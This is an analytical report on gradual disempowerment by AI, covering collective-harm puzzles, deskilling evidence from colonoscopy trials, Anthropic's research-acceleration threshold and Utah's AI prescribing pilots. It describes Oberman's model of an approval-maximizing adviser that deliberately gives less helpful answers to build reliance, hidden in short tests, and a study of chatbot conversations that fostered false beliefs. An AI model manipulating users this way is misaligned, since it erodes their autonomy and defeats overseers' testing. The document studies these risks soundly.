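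If one person in a group of 1,000 delegates to AI, she gains 5 units, but everyone in the group, including her, loses 0.01. She comes out 4.99 ahead, while the total harm is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, twice her gain. If everyone delegates, each person gains 5 but loses 10 from the thousand acts combined, and ends up 5 worse off.

| People who delegate | Result for each delegator | Result for each non-delegator | Total for all 1,000 |
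|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.99 | −0.01 | −5 |
| 250 | +2.50 | −2.50 | −1,250 |
| 500 | 0 | −5.00 | −2,500 |
| 750 | −2.50 | −7.50 | −3,750 |
| 1,000 | −5.00 | no one left | −5,000 |

The total falls from the first act of delegation, although the early delegators are better off than when they started and could honestly recommend delegating to their friends. At every point, a person does 4.99 better by delegating than by holding out, so even after the thousandth person has delegated, no one would gain by stopping alone. Parfit describes fishermen who ruin a lake in this way, each taking a larger catch and ignoring its trivial effect on each of the others.

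Delegation isn't a mistake just because the loss it causes is spread over many people. If each act took 0.004 from everyone instead of 0.01, the total loss would be 4 and delegation would benefit the group, as it would at any figure below 0.005. But a person who looks only at her own result gains 4.996 in the good case and 4.99 in the bad one, so she can hardly tell them apart.

Parfit thinks ordinary morality is poorly suited to such cases because it developed in small communities, where someone who did great harm usually left a victim with obvious grounds for complaint. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties*, similarly argues that we can no longer think of harm only as separate acts with visible effects on particular people.

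### Choices that never come to a vote

If the thousand people could vote on whether everyone or no one should delegate, they would all choose no one, but they never get that vote. The economist Alfred Kahn described this problem in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes. A hundred consumers' small choices may together produce a large market outcome that they would have rejected if asked. Kahn blamed the "narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers make their choices.

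Suppose the benefits office runs a telephone line with human staff for 1,000 claimants, at a cost of £6,000 a year. Each claimant would pay £10 a year to have the line available in case the AI makes a serious mistake. On most days, though, the AI's chat service is quicker, so claimants use that. The office counts the calls, finds hardly any, and closes the line. Hundreds of choices to use the chat service have led to the loss of a telephone line that the claimants never chose to give up and would gladly have paid £6 a year each to keep.

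Kahn claims only that the sum of small choices *may* differ from what people want. Some claimants might be happy to lose the line. Voting on one step at a time doesn't help either. The hundred citizens described earlier needed a vote on the outcome, because they passed every handover by 99 votes to 1 and all disliked the result.

Once most people have switched to the chat service, a claimant who telephones on principle can't keep the line open by herself. On Parfit's later view, she should still try if calling is no burden and there is any chance that enough others will join her. If each call takes an hour, she may just be wasting her time.

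### Who answers for the total?

Parfit shows that dividing responsibility for a result equally among the people involved can lead to terrible choices. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. Four are on their way. A fifth could join them, or could save ten other people alone. If all five go to the mine, each one's share is 20 lives, which seems better than saving ten. But the miners will survive without the fifth person, and the ten others will die if he goes to the mine. He should judge his choice by the difference it makes. Parfit later pointed out that blame doesn't come in a fixed amount to divide either, since two murderers don't each deserve half the blame of one.

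If we judge each act by the difference it makes, every delegator in the example is responsible for 10 units of damage. This method fails when somebody else would do the same thing anyway, which Venkatesh calls *pre-emption*. Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who can take a job developing chemical weapons and knows that another scientist will take it if he refuses. George's work may have very large effects, but his refusal would prevent none of them. A supplier asked to automate the next kind of decision can likewise say that refusing would prevent nothing if a competitor would do the work instead.

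The excuse is weaker when the replacement is uncertain. If there is a 90 percent chance that someone else will take a delegator's place, her refusal prevents 1 unit of damage on average instead of 10. But she gives up a gain of 5 by refusing, so appeals to her conscience alone are unlikely to stop the series.

Responsibility could instead belong to the group. Walsh argues that the duty to reduce collective harm falls on the collective and that individuals have no obligation to change their behaviour. Kagan doubts that group duties settle much, because it is unclear how a member inherits them, or what she should do when they conflict with her own. A thousand strangers also have no way to make decisions together until someone sets one up.

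The political philosopher Iris Marion Young faced the same difficulty with the clothing industry, where a factory that treats its workers better may lose orders to a harsher rival. Venkatesh explains that Young did not want to blame people for acts that make no difference, but did want to condemn the result and give people obligations to change it. On this approach, a claimant who uses the AI to save an afternoon has done little wrong, but she may still have a duty to support a rule that protects the telephone line.

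Those who can see the total have a heavier responsibility. Kahn observed that a business, unlike its customers, adds up the effects of many small choices before deciding. The minister who plans the handovers and the legislature that pays for them are in the same position. They can't excuse themselves by saying they never looked at the total, because, on Parfit's account, what people ought to do depends on what they have reason to believe, and unreasonable beliefs don't justify their acts. An official who signs the 47th handover may be unable to stop the programme, but she can tell the minister about the previous 46.

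## Does AI-driven disempowerment fit these patterns?

The benefits office gets worse after stage 25 because the invented curve makes it so. Whether AI could lead real societies down a similar path depends on why institutions serve people now and on what happens when people delegate. Kulveit and colleagues base their case on six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
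2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one system can cause losses in the others.
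6. If enough systems drift away from human interests together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even survive.

Some of the steps behind these claims are real improvements with a hidden loss, others benefit whoever takes them but harm someone else, and a few are plainly bad from the start.

### Why institutions serve people

Companies need customers, and most customers get their money by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and about 60 percent of US output has gone to labour for over a century. States also need workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out policies, and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

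Their best evidence of what happens when the dependence weakens comes from *rentier states*, whose income comes largely from sources such as oil. These governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. Profits from AI could have the same effect. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. States also support many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners, though perhaps partly because pensioners have votes and working relatives. No country has yet had a population in which hardly anyone works.

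When a tax office replaces a clerk with a cheaper and more accurate system, taxpayers gain, but the state becomes slightly less dependent on people like the clerk. Nobody records this loss, because nobody hired clerks to restrain the government. Officials could measure part of it, for example by tracking how much tax revenue comes from wages. But no figure marks the point at which a government stops needing its citizens, so that boundary is as vague as the one for being "in charge".

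### Competition and bad incentives

A firm whose managers check every AI decision will be slower than one that lets the AI act without review. Hendrycks and colleagues add that once AI determines how fast firms must work, they need more AI to keep up. AI starts by writing emails and ends up running departments and supply chains that no person could manage.

An official who refuses a handover in the benefits office stays at the present stage, but a firm that refuses may lose its customers, so it can't choose to stay where it is. The firm and all its competitors can correctly judge each step to be the better of two choices and still end up worse off than when they started.

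Taxes add to the pressure, because employers pay them on wages and pay few equivalent charges on AI. Suppose a worker costs £50,000 a year, including £10,000 in tax, and an untaxed AI system does the same job for £45,000. The employer saves £5,000 and the government loses £10,000, before counting the worker's lost wages. An accountant with everyone's figures could show that the employer gains at other people's expense.

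Workers who judge automation by its effect on their pay may also approve steps that later hurt them. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI gradually takes over every task, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. A union that judged each round of automation by its members' pay would approve the early rounds. By the time pay fell, employers would need its members less and have less reason to fear a strike. Automation can also speed up when students expect AI to take over a profession, because fewer train for it and the shortage of experts becomes a reason to hand the work to AI.

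The claim about bad incentives is simpler. Companies already profit from addictive products, and AI could find people's weaknesses faster by testing far more versions of an app or a political message. A gambling company that uses AI to keep addicts playing harms them from the first step, so we can see the harm without looking at the whole path.

The harder cases are steps that people welcome. An AI companion can offer more patience than most friends, and a lonely person may be better off with one. But as more people turn to AI for company, those who would rather have human friends find fewer people available. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about harmful ideas spreading between AI systems. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which limited the damage they could do, but ideas that spread between machines would not have that limit.

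### Losses that spread

Government measures can protect people from the effects of AI while adding to the power of an institution that has its own reasons to rely less on them. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People are far better off than they would be with no income, but they now depend on the government for it, and the government no longer relies on them. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more control over what they read.

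This mechanism resembles the invented curve, because the harm comes from how the steps combine. Paying everyone an income is much safer while the government still needs their work, and automating the government's work is safer while people earn their own living. Reviewers who assessed each change separately could reasonably approve both and miss the danger of making them together.

Kulveit and colleagues say the links between these systems are neutral towards human interests. If so, the links could spread recoveries as well as losses, as when voters make a government break up a monopoly. The argument for expecting decline is that companies, governments and individuals all have incentives to adopt more AI, so it is only as strong as the case for those incentives.

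The final claim is the most speculative. Someone who is certain of the first two claims, and gives each of the other four a 70 percent chance if the earlier ones are true, should give all six together a 24 percent chance (0.7^4). It is then unlikely that all six are true, but 24 percent is still a very high risk for a permanent catastrophe.

### Evidence from single steps

Some steps are simply improvements. *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. This is Waymo's own analysis, but the difference is large, and everyone agrees that crashes are bad. The authorities can also reverse the step, as when California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure.

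Medicine provides evidence on whether delegation weakens skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors in Poland performed without such a system after they had begun using it for some of their patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The drop has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each period lasted three months, according to Scientific American. The doctors were experienced, and The Hospitalist reports that each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

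Because the study was observational, something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres began using AI, so the doctors may have done worse because they were busier. The drop was also larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, which could happen if some of those high rates were partly luck.

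A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

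| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. The researchers had expected the gain to last, but neither group did significantly better or worse after it stopped using the AI than before it started.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so perhaps doctors become less vigilant while they have AI and recover afterwards. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high after AI as before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Norwegian result therefore counts against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but does not rule out a smaller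 one. The trial was also small, and three of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the Norwegian researchers cite, found no decline in unassisted detection either, though the doctors' added practice could have hidden one.

Using AI was an improvement for the less experienced Norwegian doctors. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from it, so even a small loss of skill would make it a bad step for them. A hospital can detect such a loss by testing its doctors with the AI switched off, but will miss it if it measures only how well they do with AI.

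Much everyday delegation to chatbots has no such clear measure of success. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 that carried this risk. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

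Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018 percent. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who adopted false beliefs showed no regret. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so.

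Among conversations that users chose to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Such risks appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

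The high ratings don't prove that users were wrong to like these conversations, since some people may want to be told what to do. But a company that kept whichever version of its chatbot users rated highest could make it more disempowering with every update, with their approval each time.

### An adviser that people stop checking

An AI that only gives advice seems safe, because people can always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how this safety can disappear. The person in the model follows the AI's advice in some share of rounds, written ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. That share changes from one round to the next:

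next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how strongly a message encourages it. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an AI for directions. She checks the directions at first, but they are usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone, although she still wants to go to the same places.

The AI in the model maximizes approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more reliant. In Oberman's numerical example, the less helpful answer earns 0.1 fewer units of approval and raises ε from 0 to 0.01. Reliant users question answers less, so the extra reliance brings 0.01 more approval in every later round. Approval counts for 5 percent less with each round of delay.

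In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains add up to about 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 the AI would lose by building reliance, so it gives the helpful answer. In a session of 16 rounds, they add up to about 0.102, so it starts to build reliance. The AI and its aims are the same in both cases, so testing it in short sessions would not reveal how it behaves in longer ones. If the relationship has no end and reliance doesn't fade, the AI's best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, after which the user follows its advice about 47 percent of the time.

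A safety check at launch might confirm that users rarely follow the advice, so no single message can change their behaviour much. But later use raises ε, the share of the time that users follow the advice. Repeating the check on single messages doesn't help if the permitted influence is defined by the current ε. A message can't change behaviour by more than ε, so every message passes, however large ε has become.

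These results describe a worst case. The model assumes that the AI plans ahead to win approval, and it measures a person's power by what she could still secure if the adviser were working against her. It leaves out people who use advice to make better plans of their own. It also leaves out Oberman's point that people may lose the ability to manage without advice, which would make the loss worse. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied fit the idea that approval can reward harmful advice, but they don't show that reliance itself raises approval.

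If growing reliance on AI makes people rate its decisions more generously, the benefits office can't rely on satisfaction surveys to detect a decline in quality. Suppose each of 40 handovers lowers the quality of decisions by half a point on a 100-point scale, while growing reliance makes people rate the same quality one point higher. Quality falls from 70 to 50, but the ratings rise from 70 to 90. Each stage gets a better review than the one before because the earlier handovers have changed the people judging it. This can happen even if "better than" is neither vague nor circular.

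### Changes in what people want and remember

Earlier steps can also change what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, which are wants that adjust to what is available. Claimants who can no longer appeal to a person may stop wanting to. Few people surveyed at stage 80 would then miss appeals, and the minister could truthfully say that the public was content.

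This kind of contentment still matters. Hardly anyone who grew up with satellite navigation misses steering by the stars, and Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of that skill as disempowerment. The minister would have good evidence if some claimants tried appealing to a person and then chose to go back to the machine, but the contentment of claimants who have never seen a human appeal is weak evidence. Oberman leaves the question of how people's preferences change to future work.

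People's point of comparison can shift as well. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a *shifting baseline*: each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, and so underestimated the long decline. On the invented curve, an official who serves from stage 40 to stage 60 sees the value fall by 20. Her successor sees it fall by 36 between stages 60 and 80, and the next official sees a fall of 52 by stage 100. Each of these losses is large enough to notice, but none of the officials sees the total fall of 108, because each measures only from the start of their own term.

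Good records can correct a shifting baseline. They help less with adaptive preferences, because people at stage 100 could read exactly what they had lost and not mind. It isn't obvious that we should side with the people at stage 0, who would have minded, since many people in 1850 would have been horrified by votes for women, and they were wrong. But we shouldn't automatically trust the people at stage 100 either, especially if the AI helped form their opinions.

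### Would people resist?

Jedlička expects people to resist a gradual loss of influence, and objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who demanded protection against AI when they went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Governments also differ in how they handle AI. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States does, and China's government keeps tight control over it. Jedlička therefore expects countries to follow different paths, instead of one "global and permanent" loss of influence.

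He also draws on *reactance*, the psychological theory that people who feel they are losing a freedom become more determined to keep it. This reaction is the opposite of an adaptive preference, and which of the two is more common may depend on how visible the loss is. A claimant may well protest if she receives a letter abolishing her right of appeal, but if her appeals take a little longer each year, she may just stop making them.

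Differences between countries would help people judge what is happening, because they could compare their own country with one that kept human officials. But the objection is less reassuring than it seems. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that governments can become more secure by suppressing unrest, and that a society could follow the gradual path for a long time before a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that countries and firms that resist will fall behind, and that AI-run police and armies would make revolts harder. The strength of this reply depends on how much those who resist would lose, which neither side estimates.

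Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They mainly answer the part about stopping it, arguing that companies that profit from AI will spend money on shaping politics and public opinion. The dispute of November 2026 and Ball's "silent consensus" show that people can notice. It is easier to believe that individuals fail to notice what is happening to them, like the users who held on to false beliefs that Claude had encouraged.

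### Could people go back?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to power grids, which nobody can switch off without immense cost. But societies sometimes replace entrenched systems despite the cost. Jedlička discusses railway gauges as an example of *lock-in*, in which early choices become hard to reverse. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped to establish a single standard.

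Lost skills may be easier to recover than people fear, as long as some experts remain. Suppose the office needs 1,000 trained officials, and each can train one newcomer a year, so that their number doubles annually. The office could return to full strength in three years if 125 officials were left, and in ten years if only one was left. The last few retirements would be disastrous, though the office could predict them from its staff list. After that, people would have to relearn the work from manuals, or from the AI if it cooperated.

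People might also know how to do the work but lack the power to demand it back. According to Kulveit and colleagues, even the worst governments in history relied on human workers and soldiers, which gave people some influence, so regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A government that relied on neither would not face that limit. This is the strongest reason to fear that a loss would be permanent, and the hardest to test, because no such government has existed. The colonoscopy trials can measure whether doctors recover a skill, which doesn't show whether a population could recover its bargaining power.

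### Small disruptions and a sudden collapse

The AI researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a different gradual path, which she calls the *accumulative* account. In this account, AI risks build up and weaken society "until a triggering event results in irreversible collapse" (quoted by Kulveit and colleagues). Jedlička lists manipulation, cyberattacks and biological threats, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights among these risks.

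In gradual disempowerment, institutions may work better than ever while people lose their influence over them, whereas in Kasirzadeh's account institutions become fragile and then break. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, combines the two. He defines gradual loss of control as a weakening that ends in a critical event, but illustrates it with Kulveit and colleagues' economic scenario, which can happen without such an event.

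Chin offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. One large sale of futures contracts, followed by selling from high-speed trading programs, drove US share prices down and briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion. Traders had spent years automating the market, and the danger became obvious within minutes. But prices recovered in less than half an hour, so while the crash shows how suddenly an automated system can fail, it doesn't support the claim that the damage would be irreversible.

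Suppose each year's new reliance on AI raises the annual chance of a collapse by one percentage point, from 1 percent in the first year to 2 percent in the second and so on. A society then has a 57 percent chance of getting through ten years but only a 10 percent chance of getting through twenty. If it judges each year by results, it will find nothing wrong until the collapse. Unlike Kagan's triggering cases, in which most acts do nothing and one does great harm, every step here does some harm by raising the risk. When people suffer for it depends on an outside shock.

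Engineers could detect the growing risk by testing how well a hospital or a bank copes without its AI. Small failures may also help, because a government embarrassed by a one-day breakdown might bring back its backup staff. Jedlička finds this kind of corrective feedback missing from Kasirzadeh's account too.

### Matching the mechanisms to the puzzles

| Mechanism | What each step is like | Closest pattern | Could someone identify a bad step? |
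|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between firms or states | A gain for the adopter and a cost to others | Harm shared among many people | Yes, by counting the effects on everyone |
| Governments needing their citizens less | An improvement with an unrecorded loss | Vague boundary | Late ones, but perhaps not the first |
| Repairs that give another institution more power | An improvement in one system and a loss in another | The invented curve, where steps interact | Yes, by reviewing the systems together |
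| Growing reliance on an adviser | A small convenience | The self-torturer | Perhaps, by comparison with a much earlier stage |
| Growing fragility | Normal results with a higher risk | Triggering cases | Yes, by testing for failure |
| Loss of the last experts | A retirement like any other | None | Yes, in advance |
| AI that exploits people's weaknesses | Harmful from the start | None | Yes, immediately |

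None of these mechanisms requires "better than" to form a cycle. An overlooked harm or a change in the people judging can explain why a step seems better even though the series ends badly. A spectrum argument would still apply if people gained more from each handover than they lost, with every effect counted, and ended up worse off, but nothing in the evidence so far looks like that.

The sorites paradox applies mainly to the question of when people stop being in charge. A government could also use it as an excuse, by arguing that it still depends on its citizens because no single automated job ended that dependence.

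The person with an AI adviser is the closest real counterpart to the self-torturer. She gets the convenience and bears most of the loss herself, and one more piece of advice rarely makes a noticeable difference. Unlike the self-torturer, she can often reduce her reliance. The Norwegian doctors gave up their AI and did about as well as before, and in Oberman's model reliance can fade when the adviser stops encouraging it. But she can't undo what she did on bad advice, such as ending a marriage.

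Competition differs from all the puzzles about a single person's choices because it doesn't depend on anyone being confused. The self-torturer can stop once she understands her situation, but a firm that understands where the series is heading, and which step is the bad one, may still lose its customers if it stops alone.

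## Rules for judging a series of steps

A legislature that no longer trusts stepwise evaluation can instead compare each stage with the original as well as with the previous one, forecast the whole path, set a limit in advance, require that people can undo the steps, or hold periodic votes on the total change. The table applies each rule to the benefits office, whose value on the invented curve peaks at 12.5 at stage 25 and falls to minus 100 at stage 100. In the table, people are assumed to notice a difference between two stages only if their values differ by at least 2.

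| Rule | Office stops at stage | Value there | Savings given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each stage only with the one before | 75 | −37.5 | 25 |
| Compare it with stage 0 as well | 51 | −1.0 | 49 |
| Compare it with the best stage so far as well | 34 | 10.9 | 66 |
| Forecast the whole path accurately | 25 | 12.5 | 75 |
| Allow no more than 30 handovers | 30 | 12 | 70 |
| Be able to undo everything within a year | 50 | 0 | 50 |
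| Vote on the total after every ten handovers | 40 | 8 | 60 |

Each handover saves 1 unit in errors and costs, so an office that stops at stage 25 gives up the 75 units it would have saved by going on to stage 100. As a result, claimants wait longer and taxpayers pay more.

### Looking further back

Someone who compares only neighbouring stages, and notices only differences of 2 or more, doesn't object until the 76th handover, when the office is already worth minus 37.5. If she also compares each stage with stage 0, she refuses the 52nd handover. This prevents a disaster, but by then the office has lost everything it had gained. If she compares each stage with the best one so far, she refuses the 35th, which would take the office 2 below its peak. She objects earlier because she is comparing stages that are far enough apart for her to notice the difference, even though her judgement is no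 sharper.

She needs good information about the earlier stages, and memories of them fade as staff change. Circumstances also change. If claims have doubled since stage 0, old records don't show how the original office would cope today. The office could deal with both problems by giving officials a random 2,000 of its 100,000 claims each year and comparing their decisions with the AI's. Claimants in the sample might wait longer, but the officials would stay in practice. The comparison would reveal a rise in errors, but not whether the public could still dismiss the AI, because individual claims don't show that.

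### Forecasting the whole path

An imperfect forecast can still be useful. On the invented curve, each handover causes a loss 0.04 larger than the one before. Analysts who estimated this increase at 0.03 would stop the office at stage 33, worth 11.2, and those who estimated 0.05 would stop it at stage 20, worth 12. But those who estimated 0.01 would let it continue to stage 98, worth minus 94. They can avoid this by comparing predicted and actual losses along the way. At stage 40, they would have predicted a total loss of 8.6, but the actual total would be 32.

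The main reason to act on a forecast is that evidence can arrive late. If the effects of each handover become clear only after 30 more handovers, the office learns at stage 56 that the 26th was a loss, and by then the office is worth minus 6.7.

Anthropic's safety policy applies similar reasoning to AI that speeds up AI research. To reach one of the policy's thresholds, the company must "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, with AI itself plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that expectations count because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time test scores show it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of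 ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models. Eight days earlier, it had added to the filing an admission that it had previously failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards.

Outsiders find it harder to check a forecast than a result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. If a minister cited a confidential forecast in support of another 20 handovers, the legislature would likewise be unable to check it.

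Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop, either. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Its plans include recording critical AI-development work and using AI to look for threats from human or AI insiders. The office's equivalent would be to hire more auditors at stage 25 and then go ahead with the 26th handover. The auditors might help people decide when to stop, but the office would still need a rule for stopping.

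### Cumulative effects in environmental law

Governments have tried to use environmental law to make agencies judge a series of steps as a whole. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations issued in 1978 required agencies to include cumulative impacts, which can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The first Trump administration dropped this requirement in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In 2025 the White House council responsible for the regulations withdrew all of them, leaving each agency to set its own procedures. The Act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, but it doesn't specifically mention cumulative ones.

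The Supreme Court also narrowed these reviews in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. It held that regulators who approved an 88-mile railway for Utah's crude oil did not have to study the effects of extra drilling and refining elsewhere, because those were separate projects. An agency may still study the combined effects, but it now has more freedom to judge one project at a time.

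European Union law goes further by requiring developers of large projects to describe how each project's effects add to those of other existing or approved projects. Under the Habitats Directive, which protects important nature sites, authorities must also consider a project in combination with others. They may approve it only if they are certain that it will not harm the site, with narrow exceptions for projects of overriding public interest.

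This limit has changed decisions. From 2015 the Netherlands let farms, roads and building projects release more nitrogen near protected sites because it expected other measures to reduce nitrogen later. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court struck down the programme because those reductions were not certain when the authorities granted the permits. The ruling held up thousands of projects, and the government cut the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres an hour, partly to make room for new housing. The ruling also showed a weakness of enforcing limits late. Builders who wanted to add a little nitrogen in 2019 had to wait because of what farms and traffic had released over decades.

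American law is weaker, because an agency that has studied a harm may approve the project anyway. Even so, in 1985 a federal appeals court stopped the Forest Service from building a logging road in Idaho until the agency had assessed the road together with the timber sales it would serve. The Dutch and American cases show that courts can make officials consider combined effects, but not how often an assessment changes a decision when nobody sues.

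### Fixed limits and the charge of arbitrariness

Any exact limit is slightly arbitrary, but on the invented curve, having a limit matters much more than which number the office picks. Any limit from 10 to 40 leaves the office with a value of at least 8, and any limit from 1 to 49 leaves it better off than at stage 0.

Endicott, as Asgeirsson reports, holds that vague laws treat like cases differently, give officials discretion and make decisions hard to predict. If the law told the office to stop "before people lose meaningful control", a minister who wanted one more handover would use that discretion to allow it. An exact limit, such as 30 kinds of decision, prevents this but counts checking a form the same as hearing an appeal. A supplier could also merge ten kinds into one called "eligibility" and hand them over as a single step. The legislature could reduce both problems by naming the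 powers that people must keep, such as hearing appeals, writing the rules and dismissing the AI.

People may also disagree about whether they have reached the limit. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration of its research below a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take "doubling" to refer to the productivity of researchers instead of the pace of progress, so the term needed a clearer definition.

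Nothing important happens between 1.97 and 2, so it makes little sense to do nothing at 1.97 and a great deal at 2. The office could tighten its checks gradually, with outside audits from stage 20, a public hearing before each handover from stage 25, and no handovers after stage 30. A mistake about the exact stage would then matter less.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah sets conditions for loosening oversight of medical AI but doesn't limit how much it may hand over to AI in total. In autumn 2026, the state let an AI system from Nolla Health begin issuing new prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by doctors, and *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the details. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each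 prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions afterwards each day. In the third, a doctor checks a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a somewhat different schedule, in which two doctors approve each prescription at first, with later reviews weekly, then monthly. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95 percent of the time and miss none of the cases it must refuse or refer. A severe harm to a patient brings back full human review. Other pilots have stricter conditions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion Health's system must agree with clinicians on more than 98 percent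 of its first 250 renewal requests and then on 99 percent of the next 1,000.

These trials are too small to rule out rare harms. If none of 500 patients suffers a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This matters little for acne creams, which are unlikely to be so dangerous, but would matter a great deal for heart medicine.

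Utah also judges each product separately. In a set of slides, the state asked advisers to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Even if all 40 products proved safe, together they could take away the routine cases that trainee doctors learn from. The policy office reports to the legislature every year on the agreements in place, and that report could cover their combined effect on doctors and patients.

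In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board objected to a pilot in which the company Doctronic was testing an AI that renews existing prescriptions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board was worried that the AI would later authorise refills without a doctor's review. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused on the ground that a doctor still reviewed every refill. That answer addresses the present step, so it is adequate only if the state is prepared to refuse the later phases, as its agreement with Doctronic allows.

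According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. The state has since made one condition stricter. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before it can apply to leave the first phase.

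### Why approving everything can weaken oversight

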